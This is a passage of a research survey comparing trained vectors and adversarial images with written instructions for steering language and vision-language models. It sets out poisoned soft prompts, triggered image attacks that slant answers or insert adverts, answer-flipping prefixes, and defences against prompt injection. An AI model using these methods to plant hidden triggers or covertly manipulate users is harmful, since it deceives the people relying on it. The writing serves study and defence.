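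Compression and fine-tuning can legitimately change many rows, which makes the comparison less conclusive. A replaced row should still stand out if its change is much larger than the changes to other rows. A new token has no official row for comparison, so the user would have to examine every addition to the vocabulary.

A user without an official copy to compare against could look for unusual rows in the embedding table. Hewitt and colleagues found that training sometimes made their vectors unusually long, but an extra term in the loss could keep the length near 1 and tended to improve results slightly when they trained on varied prompts. Yan and colleagues tested a check that removes tokens whose embeddings have abnormal variance from the prompt. It lowered EmbedX's success rate by only 14 to 28 points, probably because they had kept the vector close to ordinary embeddings.

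A user could also add each token in turn to a few ordinary questions and look for one that drastically changes the answers. That is feasible for 32,000 tokens, but an attacker can spread the behaviour over several tokens, and testing just the ordered pairs would mean trying about a billion combinations.

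## Images that act as soft prompts, compared with written instructions

Models that accept pictures allow a more direct comparison between learned vectors and written instructions. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024, revised 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the same goal in two ways, as a sentence and as a small change to a picture. They are a different team from those who hid rules in customised assistants and made reasoning models run endlessly.

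### How a picture reaches the language model

In LLaVA, a widely used open vision-language model, a small network converts the vectors from the image encoder to the format of word embeddings. The language model then receives

[V(x); E(q)]

where x is the picture, V(x) its vectors and E(q) the embeddings of the user's question. V(x) occupies the same place as the trained vectors of a soft prompt. It can also be much longer than most soft prompts, since each picture becomes 576 vectors in the version of LLaVA that Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) used in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*. Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024), in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, found that these vectors lie in a region of their own, away from the embeddings of text in any language.

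An attacker who can only supply a picture cannot choose V(x) freely, so backpropagation runs through the language model and the encoder to find a change δ to the pixels that lowers

L(δ) = Σ −log Pr(y | [V(x + δ); E(q)])

over a set of questions q and wanted answers y. Zhang and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by at most about an eighth of its range.

The attack aims for answers that respond correctly to the question about the picture and have the slant the attacker wants. One loss term is enough because every training answer y meets both aims. Earlier attacks often trained pictures on fixed harmful sentences, so the model's output was unrelated to the picture or the question. This attack has no trigger, and the slant is meant to appear in every answer.

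### Twelve goals in three models

The researchers tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use the language model Vicuna 13B, and a version of LLaVA that uses Llama 2 13B. They had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each of 15 photographs and answer them in line with each of 12 goals. They trained on 40 questions per photograph and tested on the other 60, giving 900 test questions per goal and model.

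Classifiers evaluated the tone, formality and language of the answers, and ChatGPT evaluated political slant and advertising. A web link counted only if it matched the intended one exactly. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of answers that met the goal with no instruction, with a written instruction and with an altered image, in that order.

| Goal | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
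| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Neutral tone | 66 / 78 / 70 | 84 / 82 / 85 | 63 / 69 / 83 |
| English | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| French | 0 / 77 / 79 | 0 / 8 / 31 | 0 / 5 / 36 |
| Formal style | 99 / 100 / 97 | 98 / 98 / 99 | 94 / 13 / 98 |
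| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Democratic slant | 0 / 15 / 38 | 0 / 37 / 15 | 0 / 10 / 37 |
| Added advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Added web link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The image scored higher than the text in 25 of the 36 pairs and lower in 9, with 2 ties. On InstructBLIP, it scored higher in 11 of 12 pairs. On each of the other two models, it scored higher in 7 pairs and lower in 4, with 1 tie.

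These models mostly produce neutral, formal answers in English anyway, so those three goals are a weak test of either method. The image did better in 20 of the other 27 pairs, and the text in 7. One of the 20 is not really a success, because InstructBLIP gave more negative answers with no instruction (26%) than with the image (18%). Neither method was reliable, as the image met the goal an average of 35% of the time over these 27 pairs and the text 27%.

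A written instruction to answer formally cut InstructBLIP's share of formal answers from 94% to 13%, so its 99% rate of informal answers when asked for them may not mean it was following the instruction.

The models still discussed the pictures when shown the altered images. ChatGPT judged 96% to 98% of their answers relevant to the question and the original photograph, compared with none for an older attack that trained images on harmful sentences. Relevance is a weaker test than correctness, and the researchers scored it separately from the slant.

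### An unequal contest

The comparison used only one wording of the written instruction for each goal. For tone and style, the instruction asked for an answer with a particular "spin", which is an odd way to request formality. ChatGPT followed the same wording well enough to produce the training data, but a different phrasing might have worked better on weaker models, and the researchers did not search for one.

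The researchers tuned the image much more than the written instructions, training it separately for each photograph, goal and model on 40 sample answers. The results therefore cannot separate the three explanations for the advantage of soft prompts: a larger space of inputs, direct training on the output, and no need for the model to interpret a rule.

The images could also have scored higher. On MiniGPT-4, the image scored 44% on positive tone, compared with 61% for text. The image's score rose to 83% when the researchers limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel, with the loosest limit they tried. Images trained on MiniGPT-4 made LLaVA's answers positive 47% of the time, compared with 41% for images trained on LLaVA itself. In that test, the researchers kept the best of ten saved versions of each image, which may explain the difference.

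### Did visual training suppress abilities?

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on image descriptions suppressed some abilities of the underlying language models, and that the altered images recover them. For example, LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but it did so 21% of the time with an altered image. In one published example, MiniGPT-4 refused a written request to talk like a fictional character, but an image got it to talk that way.

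A simpler reading is that these models followed written instructions poorly, whatever the reason, and that a trained image doesn't depend on that skill. The scores fit this well. Excluding the three default goals, text succeeded at least half the time in six pairs. Text won four of them, and the image won the other two by one and two points. In the remaining 21 pairs, the image won 18 but never scored above 51%. Part of this pattern is automatic, because a low text score is easier to beat, but the image's large leads do come from very weak text scores.

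The conjecture also claims that visual training causes the weakness and that vectors can undo it. There is good evidence for the first claim in some models. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) added vision to Salamandra, a language model trained on 35 European languages, using picture data only in English. When asked in Spanish to describe a picture, the resulting model answered in Spanish 4.4% of the time. This rose to 92.9% when they mixed text in many languages into the last three of the four training stages, and to 38.4% when they added that text only in the final stage.

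Shiono and colleagues measured instruction-following directly by telling models which labels to use for a classification task, including meaningless or reversed ones. Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both got worse at this after training on LLaVA's standard data. The models often gave the right label but put it in a full sentence when told to give only the label. Adding 5,000 examples with instructions about the answer's format, about 3% of the data, substantially reduced the decline. This supports the conjecture, but also the simpler reading, because any written baseline will look weak on a model that doesn't follow such instructions.

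The evidence on recovery is more indirect. Hinck and colleagues asked models the same questions about a picture and about a written description of it. In four LLaVA-style models, the picture usually made answers in the wrong language more common, by up to 53 percentage points. The researchers then ran the sentence "Describe this image in detail" through the language model in English and in the target language, and took the difference between the activations a third of the way through the layers. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, adding this difference during later answers removed 42% of the increase in wrong-language answers. The model could evidently still use the other languages, and adding a vector could make it do so more often without retraining.

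Hinck and colleagues also found that translating the training data into Chinese made the loss 16 points worse, and translating it into German made it 37 points worse. If English training data had suppressed other languages, as conjectured, translation should have reduced the loss. They suggest that poor machine translation may be to blame.

In *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, Nordby (2025) trained soft prompts to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, predict ordinary text as it had before chat training. The prompts partly recovered this behaviour. This is the closest of these results to the proposed mechanism, although the model was small and could not process images.

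InstructBLIP is the hardest case for the conjecture. Its developers kept Vicuna's weights frozen when they added vision, so visual training cannot have removed anything from the language model. Yet the image had its largest lead over text on InstructBLIP. MiniGPT-4 also uses Vicuna, and it followed the instruction to answer in Spanish 79% of the time, compared with 1% for InstructBLIP. The difference must come from what surrounds Vicuna, such as the picture vectors or the prompt format. InstructBLIP's training may have produced picture vectors that make Vicuna tend to write brief English descriptions, in which case an altered image would only need to weaken that tendency.

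A simple check would be to give Vicuna and Llama 2 the same written instructions without any picture, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Nordby's work suggests a finer test. He measures how accessible a behaviour is by the smallest number of trained vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold:

C = min { n : L(n) ≤ T }

where L(n) is the loss with a soft prompt of n vectors. If visual training suppresses Spanish without erasing it, C should rise after that training but a soft prompt should still reach the threshold. If C stays the same while the written instruction stops working, the training has damaged instruction-following and left the Spanish as accessible as before.

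### Newer models

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, made a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Llama 3.2 11B. They tried to give the models preferences, such as seeking power or criticising the person in a photograph, using either a trained image or a system prompt. They trained the images on pairs of answers, making the wanted answer more likely and its opposite less likely.

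In a test where the model chose between two answers, the image outperformed the system prompt on all nine goals with LLaVA and on eight of nine with Llama. For power-seeking, LLaVA scored 97.5% with the image and 62.0% with the system prompt, while Llama scored 89.0% and 68.0%. The exception was criticising a person, where Llama chose the critical answer 83.3% of the time with the system prompt and 50.0% with the image.

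Written instructions compared more favourably with a more general attack, a border that the researchers trained once and then put around new pictures. The border was meant to make the model disparage landscapes, food or people. On Llama, the system prompt worked 96% to 100% of the time and the border 72% to 100%. On LLaVA, the system prompt worked 46% to 50% of the time and the border 53% to 58%.

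Llama's better response to text fits what is known about its training. Pikabea and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 froze the language model while adding vision, which helps preserve its earlier abilities. Llama also processes images through separate attention layers instead of placing their vectors among the word embeddings, so an altered image is not strictly a soft prompt for Llama.

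Choosing an answer is easier than writing one, and the system prompt outperformed the border only at choosing. With the system prompt, Llama picked the disparaging answer about people 96% of the time, compared with 72% with the border. But when Llama wrote its own answers, GPT-4o rated them only 1.48 on a scale from 1 to 5 with the system prompt, compared with 2.56 with the border. The rating also rewarded detail, which may have favoured the images because they were trained on complete answers.

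Lan and colleagues also tested an older method, Image Hijacks, which can train an image to reproduce a model's response to a written instruction. They attribute its weak results to the models' limited ability to follow such instructions. Their own images, trained on the desired answers, did better in the two-choice test for all nine goals on both models. The training target therefore seems to matter even when both attacks use images.

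They also attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but without a written baseline. Current models may leave little room to improve on written instructions for simple goals. *A Heart Means Recursion* (October 2026) examines whether ordinary pictures influence how models solve problems. For comparison, it also reports results for written instructions, which made every tested model use the intended method 100% of the time, so a learned image could at best match them.

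### Adding a trigger

The images described so far try to affect every answer. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained images that change the answer only when the user raises a chosen topic, such as which shares to buy. An image usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, so it can still have an effect many turns later. Their loss has two terms:

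L(δ) = −log Pr(y | x + δ, q) − log Pr(t | x + δ, c, r)

Here q is an ordinary first question, y is its normal answer, c is the conversation that follows, r is a question on the trigger topic, and t is the answer the attacker wants. The loss is essentially the same as for a poisoned soft prompt, with pixels in place of free vectors. During training, the researchers varied the length of c so that the image would work at different points in a conversation.

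The experiments covered Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, on four goals with 20 pictures per goal. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the intended answer when the trigger topic came up and had not mentioned it in any earlier answer. For every model and goal, the attack succeeded with some of the pictures. It could still work after more than 25 unrelated turns, although training had used at most eight. Rewording the questions lowered success only slightly. Qwen3-VL was generally more resistant than Qwen2.5-VL.

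An image trained only to produce the attacker's answer, without the first term or any intervening conversation, failed almost completely after the first turn. It also tended to reveal the attacker's message in unrelated answers.

These models are all instruction-tuned, unlike those in the studies of poisoned soft prompts. The experiment therefore shows that a learned continuous input can make a frozen chat model's behaviour depend on a condition. Schlarmann and Hein did not test a written rule, so the experiment does not show that the image is more reliable than one. The earlier turns were unrelated to the trigger topic, so it is unclear how often the image would wrongly trigger the behaviour on a similar topic.

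### Transfer and filtering

Zhang and colleagues trained images on MiniGPT-4 and tested them on other models, where they worked least well on GPT-4o. Positive answers fell from 28% to 23% and negative answers rose only from 5% to 6%, though neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%. Schlarmann and Hein found that their images worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen3-VL, so a company that builds on a public model may inherit the weakness.

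A service that receives images can disturb the altered pixels before the model processes them. On MiniGPT-4, JPEG compression cut the image's success rate at producing a positive tone from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for clean images. But when the researchers put the change in a visible patch and trained it to work at different positions, it still succeeded 52% of the time after compression. Lan and colleagues found that heavy compression cut the success rate of one of their attacks on LLaVA from 74.1% to 29.6%, compared with 18.5% for the clean image, but it also visibly damaged the image.

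## Learned prefixes and logical answers in Qwen and Gemma models

An attacker who uses an image can change the model's input vectors only as far as the pixels allow. Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained the vectors directly and used them to overturn correct answers to logic problems given by three recent open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B. According to Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Chen calls the trained vectors a soft prefix, but they are soft prompts because they enter only at the input, while Li and Liang's prefixes enter at every layer.

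### Why syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, such as "All R are Q. All Q are P. Therefore all R are P." Any groups that fit these premises also fit the conclusion, so the argument is valid. Chen asked the models whether syllogisms were valid and whether they were satisfiable, meaning that all three statements can be true together. If the conclusion were instead "Some R are not P", the three statements would contradict each other and be unsatisfiable.

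A program can answer both questions with certainty. Three groups divide the world into eight regions, such as things that are R and Q but not P, and each statement requires certain regions to be empty or occupied. The program checks every possible combination of empty and occupied regions. Chen assumed that no group is empty, a traditional convention that affects some labels. Because no human rater or AI judge decides what is correct, a changed answer is definitely an error.

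There are 256 logical forms, of which 24 are valid and 24 unsatisfiable. Chen wrote each form in four ways, using meaningful words, repeated words, simple symbols or random strings. Half the forms went into training, a quarter into development and a quarter into testing. All four wordings of a form went into the same set, so the soft prompts were tested on logical forms they had never been trained on.

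Most of the soft prompts were meant to change "valid" to "invalid" or "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable". Extra information cannot justify either change, because a conclusion that follows from two premises still follows from three, and adding a statement never removes a contradiction. The new answer is therefore wrong even if the model treats the soft prompt as another premise. In the published prompt templates, the model is also told to ignore anything that comes before the instructions.

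### How many correct answers changed

The model answers every targeted problem correctly without the soft prompt, and the flip rate is the share it gets wrong with the soft prompt. Chen measured it by comparing the model's scores for the two allowed answers. The table gives averages over many trained soft prompts, all tested on unseen logical forms.

| Model | Change | Wording used in training | New wording | Rephrased question |
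|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 93.8% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Valid to invalid | 81.2% | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 85.4% | 90.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Valid to invalid | 89.6% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Unsatisfiable to satisfiable | 40.9% | 39.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Valid to invalid | 60.9% | 56.2% | 54.4% |

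These figures are imprecise because the test set has only six valid and six unsatisfiable forms. For the two larger models, Chen repeated the experiment four times so that all 24 forms of each kind appeared in the test set. Gemma's flip rate on valid arguments was between 90.6% and 99.0%, while Qwen3.6's was between 56.4% and 93.6%. Gemma had looked more resistant than Qwen3.6 on these problems in the original split, so that split is a poor basis for ranking model families.

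Random vectors of matching size flipped between 0% and 24.0% of answers in the repeated tests, and the learned vectors flipped more in all 16 comparisons. But the flip rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 83.3%, among 32 soft prompts that Chen trained to make Qwen3.6 call valid arguments invalid.

An attacker could train several soft prompts and keep the best. Chen did this with the development problems, then had the models write out their answers to the test problems. The chosen soft prompts flipped 97.2% to 100% of Qwen3.6's answers and 66.7% to 80.6% of Qwen3-8B's. They also flipped 92.9% and 94.4% of Gemma's answers about satisfiability in two answer formats. Chen gives no such figure for Gemma on validity because the scoring program could not read most of its written answers, even without a soft prompt.

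The models had to answer immediately, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Chen did not test whether they would recover the right answer if they could reason first.

### A preference for one answer

A model that answers "invalid" to every syllogism gets all the invalid ones right. It would have a flip rate of 100% and make no new mistakes on the other problems. The training loss has a term that rewards correct answers, but it hardly discourages this behaviour because most syllogisms are invalid, and "invalid" is also the answer the soft prompt is meant to produce.

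Qwen3.6 came close to this behaviour. In the tests in the table, it gave the wanted answer to 96.2% to 99.0% of all eligible problems. Chen randomly changed whether A or B stood for "invalid", so a preference for one letter does not explain the result. A plain bias towards the wanted answer can reproduce much of the effect, though. When Chen removed the soft prompt and added two points to the model's score for that answer, 75.0% of the unsatisfiable problems and 78.3% of the valid ones flipped, with no errors on the rest.

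To see how closely each soft prompt resembled a plain bias, Chen compared the model's scores with and without it. The margin M(x) is the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the other one. If the soft prompt only adds a fixed bias b, then

M_with(x) = M_without(x) + b

For example, if b = 5, a margin of −3 becomes +2 and the answer flips, while a margin of −6 becomes −1 and the answer stays correct. Chen estimated b from the development problems and used it to predict which targeted test answers would flip. Median prediction accuracy was 82% to 96% for Gemma, depending on the task and answer format, but 10% to 46% for the two Qwen models.

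Using one value of b for the targeted problems and another for the rest raised the Qwen figures to between 51% and 79%, so the vectors evidently moved the two kinds of problem by different amounts. They could do this without detecting validity. A soft prompt that pushed every problem towards the same final margin would move the valid arguments furthest, because they start furthest from it.

Qwen3-8B also got 7.6% to 18.0% of the other problems wrong, compared with at most 1.8% for the larger models. The wanted answer was correct on those problems, so a preference for it can't have caused the errors. The vectors must also have disrupted the task in some other way.

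Flipping answers in the opposite direction was harder. Soft prompts trained to turn "invalid" into "valid" succeeded on 31.1% to 39.8% of problems for Qwen3.6 and 18.2% for Gemma. For "satisfiable" to "unsatisfiable", the rates were 25.2% to 32.8% for Qwen3.6 and 7.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Most of the training problems in these tests had the answer that the soft prompt was meant to change, so the term rewarding correct answers worked against the change.

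Chen also tested where the soft prompt acts by replacing activations in a late layer with those from a run without the vectors. Replacing them at every position of the ordinary prompt removed 74% to 82% of the change in margin, while replacing them only at the syllogism removed almost none. This suggests that the vectors mainly affect how the model handles the instructions and answer options. But by a late layer, the model has probably already extracted the relevant information from the syllogism, so the result does not show that the vectors left its logical processing intact.

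The order of the vectors mattered much more in Gemma than in Qwen3-8B. Shuffling them reduced the average change in margin from 18.28 to 1.34 in Gemma, but only from 19.43 to 16.86 in Qwen3-8B. The vectors in Qwen3-8B seem to act largely independently of one another, while those in Gemma work as a sequence.

### Does this count as triggered behaviour?

The soft prompt makes the model prefer "invalid" or "satisfiable" on nearly every problem. This preference causes an error only where that answer is wrong, so the errors fall mainly on valid arguments or unsatisfiable statements. That pattern may look like a backdoor triggered by a logical property, but the behaviour is closer to that of the broken classifier that calls every review positive.

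Chen's training data also lacks the paired texts, with and without a trigger, that made the poisoned soft prompts of Du and colleagues selective. The four wordings could provide a good test of selectivity if one trained a soft prompt to flip answers only when the problem uses random strings and to preserve them when the same problem uses meaningful words. Chen found that soft prompts trained on one wording usually work on the others. This is useful for overturning answers in general, but a hidden trigger requires a soft prompt that changes answers only when the trigger is present.

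The soft prompts' effect depends roughly on the type of question. Soft prompts trained on one task flipped at most 12.1% of Qwen3.6's answers on the other. Those trained to make Gemma answer "invalid" changed only 1.4% of its "satisfiable" answers to "unsatisfiable", but even soft prompts trained for that purpose rarely produced that change. Chen did not train for this separation, and it may arise simply because the two tasks use different answer words. Chen interprets the main effect as a broad answer preference rather than selective editing of the model's logic.

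Chen concludes that accuracy and stability are separate properties. A model can solve a problem correctly but get it wrong when something irrelevant comes before it. The more regular shifts in Gemma's scores suggest that two models with similar flip rates may fail in different ways. The experiments cover a small part of logic and use vectors trained to cause errors, so they do not show how often ordinary context would have the same effect.

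### Ordinary text in the same position

In a test on Qwen3.6 only, Chen also placed short, readable phrases unrelated to the problem before the instructions. The phrases came from a bank that Chen had checked for neutrality, but Chen does not give its size. Chen ran two searches for each combination of task and answer format, eight in all, and used the development problems to choose the phrases.

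The chosen phrases flipped at most 12.5% of the targeted development problems, or about three. In one case, a few unrelated nouns made Qwen3.6 call a valid argument invalid. None of the chosen phrases flipped any of the targeted test problems. Even random vectors selected in a similar way did better. The best 20 of 1,000 flipped an average of 2.3% of the unsatisfiable test problems and 13.9% of the valid ones.

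This comparison shows that training matters, but not that vectors work better than words. The phrases were meant to be irrelevant, so they wouldn't be expected to make the model consistently prefer "invalid". Chen reports no tests of a written instruction to give that answer, or of text optimised for the same goal as the vectors. A written instruction would also be at a disadvantage, because the prompt tells the model to ignore whatever comes before the task.

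Optimised text can transfer to new problems in at least some models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single word that would disrupt models' judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the best word to the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on unseen pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first. This happened in three models, including one that was not used in the search. The models were small and predated the chatbot era, and the effective words exploited known biases in their training data. Wallace and colleagues call such a word a universal trigger because it works on almost any input, but nobody had planted a backdoor in these models.

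In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, a different team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), searched for five-token texts to put before mathematics problems. The texts lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 40.7% to 25.3% and that of a small DeepSeek model from 77.3% to 61.4%. Because each problem had its own search, the experiment does not test whether one text works on many problems. A model built on the same Llama but trained to reason in vectors instead of words fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. Written reasoning may therefore offer some protection, which makes its absence from the syllogism tests more important.

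### Supplying a missing format

Soft prompts can also help a model give its answers in the form a test requires. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) used them on base models, which have not yet had instruction tuning and often fail to do this even when they can work out the answer. In a blog post about the work, Erkan gives the example of a base model that correctly calculates that a girl has 16 seashells, but then repeats the question and produces a wrong answer, so the scoring program gives it no credit.

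The researchers trained only ten vectors, for about 80 steps, on examples from each test's training data. They tested this on seven models and seven datasets and measured knowledge separately from format. For multiple-choice questions, they checked which option the model assigned the highest probability. For open questions, they used another language model to check whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. The share of answers in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the measure of knowledge stayed flat.

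The soft prompts also did much better than the tests' usual written prompts, with or without three worked examples. Even models with further training sometimes benefited. This is good evidence that vectors can make up for a weakness in following written requirements, and it fits Petrov and colleagues' view that prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has. But the format is the same for every question, so the vectors did not have to encode a condition for when to use it.

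*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared soft prompts with more detailed written instructions. Two Qwen 3.5 models and two Llama models rated chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each model received a short description of the scale, the longer guideline written for human raters, or the short description preceded by 32 trained vectors.

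Scores measure agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.539 with the short description, partly because it reversed the scale. It scored 0.644 with the guideline and averaged 0.752 with the vectors over three training runs. In the main comparison, the vectors beat both written versions for every model and every quality. However, the vectors were trained using 9,615 rated examples, which the researchers did not use to improve the written instructions.

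For the larger Qwen model, the vectors worked slightly better when the researchers removed the written description. The scoring program then chose the most likely of the five digits, so the model could not fail by answering in the wrong format. Llama 3.1 8B still needed the description, and its agreement on toxicity fell to 0.583 without it.

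## Learned vectors that resist injected text

A defender can also train vectors to make a model ignore malicious text. *Soft Begging* proposed this in 2024 as an alternative to written instructions, and conjectured that vectors would always control a model more effectively than text. Later experiments support a more limited claim.

### Training vectors to ignore an injected instruction

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on prompt injection in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. (This project is separate from Chen's study of syllogisms.) In their tests, the model receives a trusted instruction, such as a request to correct a text's grammar, followed by the untrusted text. An attacker can add instructions to the text but cannot change the trusted instruction. The attack succeeds if the model follows the added instruction, even if it also does the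 user's task.

The defence, called DefensiveTokens, is a soft prompt of five vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, placed before the whole input. A model's developer would train the vectors once and release them with the model. Anyone building on the model could then include them when handling untrusted text and leave them out otherwise.

The researchers started from about 51,000 examples of instructions. They left half unchanged and inserted an extra instruction into the data of the other half. In both halves, the target was the frozen model's own answer to the clean version. The loss is

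L(p) = Σ_C −log Pr(f(x) | [p; E(x)]) + Σ_A −log Pr(f(x) | [p; E(x ⊕ z)])

where C is the clean half, A is the attacked half, z is the injected instruction and f(x) is the frozen model's answer to x with neither the injection nor the vectors.

The loss for a poisoned soft prompt has the same two parts, except that its second term rewards the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. In the defence, the injected text takes the place of the trigger, and the second term rewards the ordinary answer.

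The condition depends on where an instruction appears, which is more abstract than whether a rare word is present. The model should answer a question in the trusted part and ignore the same question in the data. A general tendency to treat everything in the data as material to work on would satisfy both terms, even if the model didn't recognise attacks. The test injections did not appear in training, so memorising particular sentences would not have been enough.

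### Vectors compared with words and retrained weights

Chen and colleagues trained vectors for four instruction-tuned models and compared them with three defences written as text. The "reminder" tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the "sandwich" repeats the user's task after the data. The third, TextGrad, uses GPT-4o to automatically improve a defensive prompt based on feedback on its results. They also tested two defences that train the model's weights, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ uses the same examples and loss as the vectors, so comparing the two shows what is lost by training only five vectors instead of the weights.

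The table gives results on SEP, a set of about 9,100 texts that each contain a different injected request. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate. The second, a measure of usefulness, is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to those of the undefended Llama 3 8B.

| Model | No defence | Reminder | Sandwich | TextGrad | Vectors | StruQ (all weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
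| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 / 50.0 | 75.2 / 48.3 | 63.4 / 46.9 | 3.5 / 1.1 | 3.2 / 51.6 | 0.4 / 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 / 54.7 | 50.6 / 52.5 | 55.0 / 51.5 | 22.1 / 36.3 | 2.8 / 53.8 | 0.2 / 52.9 |
| Falcon3 7B | 80.8 / 50.5 | 83.4 / 51.8 | 68.4 / 49.8 | 80.6 / 47.0 | 6.7 / 48.3 | 2.0 / 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 / 54.1 | 85.0 / 50.7 | 70.2 / 53.3 | 90.2 / 36.1 | 4.3 / 50.5 | 2.0 / 50.5 |

The vectors lowered the attack success rate to below 7% on every model, while the two hand-written defences never brought it below 50%. TextGrad matched the vectors on Llama 3, but the prompt it found made the model nearly useless. Retraining all the weights stopped slightly more attacks than the vectors did, but it made Falcon3 much less useful.

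Results on other tests were similar, with some exceptions. On TaskTracker, which has 31,000 examples, attacks succeeded on average 0.24% of the time with the vectors, 0.20% to 0.51% with retrained weights and over 11% with written defences. On InjecAgent, where attacks try to make the model misuse a tool, the vectors cut the average success rate from 26.6% to 5.2%. But on Qwen2.5 the sandwich defence did better than the vectors, at 11.7% against 15.8%. In a test of only 55 cases, the reminder and the vectors tied on Llama 3.1.

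The vectors were much weaker against an attacker who knew them and had the model's weights, and who used gradients to search for effective attack text. This attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on average without a defence. With the vectors, the average fell to 48.8%, ranging from 24.6% on Llama 3.1 to 73.6% on Qwen2.5. The attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time against both hand-written defences. StruQ with all weights trained held the rate to between 2.9% and 48.8%.

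This is the most direct comparison so far of a soft prompt and written instructions, because both had the same aim on the same instruction-tuned models. It is good evidence that a few trained vectors can make a model apply a condition more reliably than a short sentence does. But it doesn't show that the advantage comes from using vectors instead of words, because the training data and feedback also differed. Each hand-written defence had only one wording. TextGrad used a language model's comments and saw at most 1,200 examples (150 steps of eight), while the vectors were adjusted using exact gradients on about 51,000.

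A written reminder may also be easier to override than the vectors because injected text can include a command to disregard earlier instructions, which would cover the reminder. Ordinary injected text has no comparable way to refer to the vectors, although text found by gradient search can still defeat them.

### Do the vectors need to be so large?

Chen and colleagues attribute the trained vectors' resistance to a larger space of possibilities than vocabulary tokens offer. In Llama 3.1, the absolute values of the numbers in each vector add up to an average of 34 for vocabulary tokens and 4,332 for the trained vectors. They conclude that finding real tokens with a similar effect is almost impossible.

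Most of that size probably comes from the starting values. The researchers drew these at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their average absolute value is about 0.8. In a vector of 4,096 such numbers, the absolute values already sum to about 3,270 before training.

They also tried starting 20 vectors from the embeddings of a written defence instead of from random numbers. On AlpacaFarm, a set of 208 everyday tasks, no attack succeeded with either starting point. Usefulness, measured against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, was 25.7% when training started from text and 29.0% when it started from random numbers. With a single vector, the starting point also affected security. The attack success rate was 0.5% when training started from random numbers and 7.7% when it started from the embedding of a space.

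The number of vectors mattered more for some models than others. One vector brought the success rate of AlpacaFarm attacks below 1% on both Llama models, but the attacks still succeeded 70.2% of the time on Falcon3 and 38.9% on Qwen2.5. Five vectors lowered these rates to 4.8% and 1.0%.

The vectors' position also mattered. Putting five vectors at the end of Llama 3.1's input stopped every attack but cut usefulness from 28.5% to 5.1%. Llama processes text from left to right, so vectors at the end can't change how it processes the instruction and data before them.

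Training was much more consistent than in Chen's study of syllogisms. Over five runs on Llama 3.1, the success rate on SEP ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%.

### A cost that the first tests missed

*Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) retested DefensiveTokens on Llama 3.1 8B. Penman used SEP differently, placing the same extra question either in the data, where the model should ignore it, or in the trusted instruction, where it should answer. "Separation" is the share of questions the model ignored in the data, among those it answered in the trusted instruction. The last column covers attacks that people wrote in an online game to get past a model guarding an access code.

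| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Separation | Trusted question answered | Game attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 91.3% | 68.9% |
| Written markers around the data | 66.9% | 91.7% | 45.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 80.7% | 55.3% | 36.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign (retrained weights) | 97.9% | 78.7% | 43.2% |
| Semantic Overlays | 99.3% | 89.3% | 4.4% |

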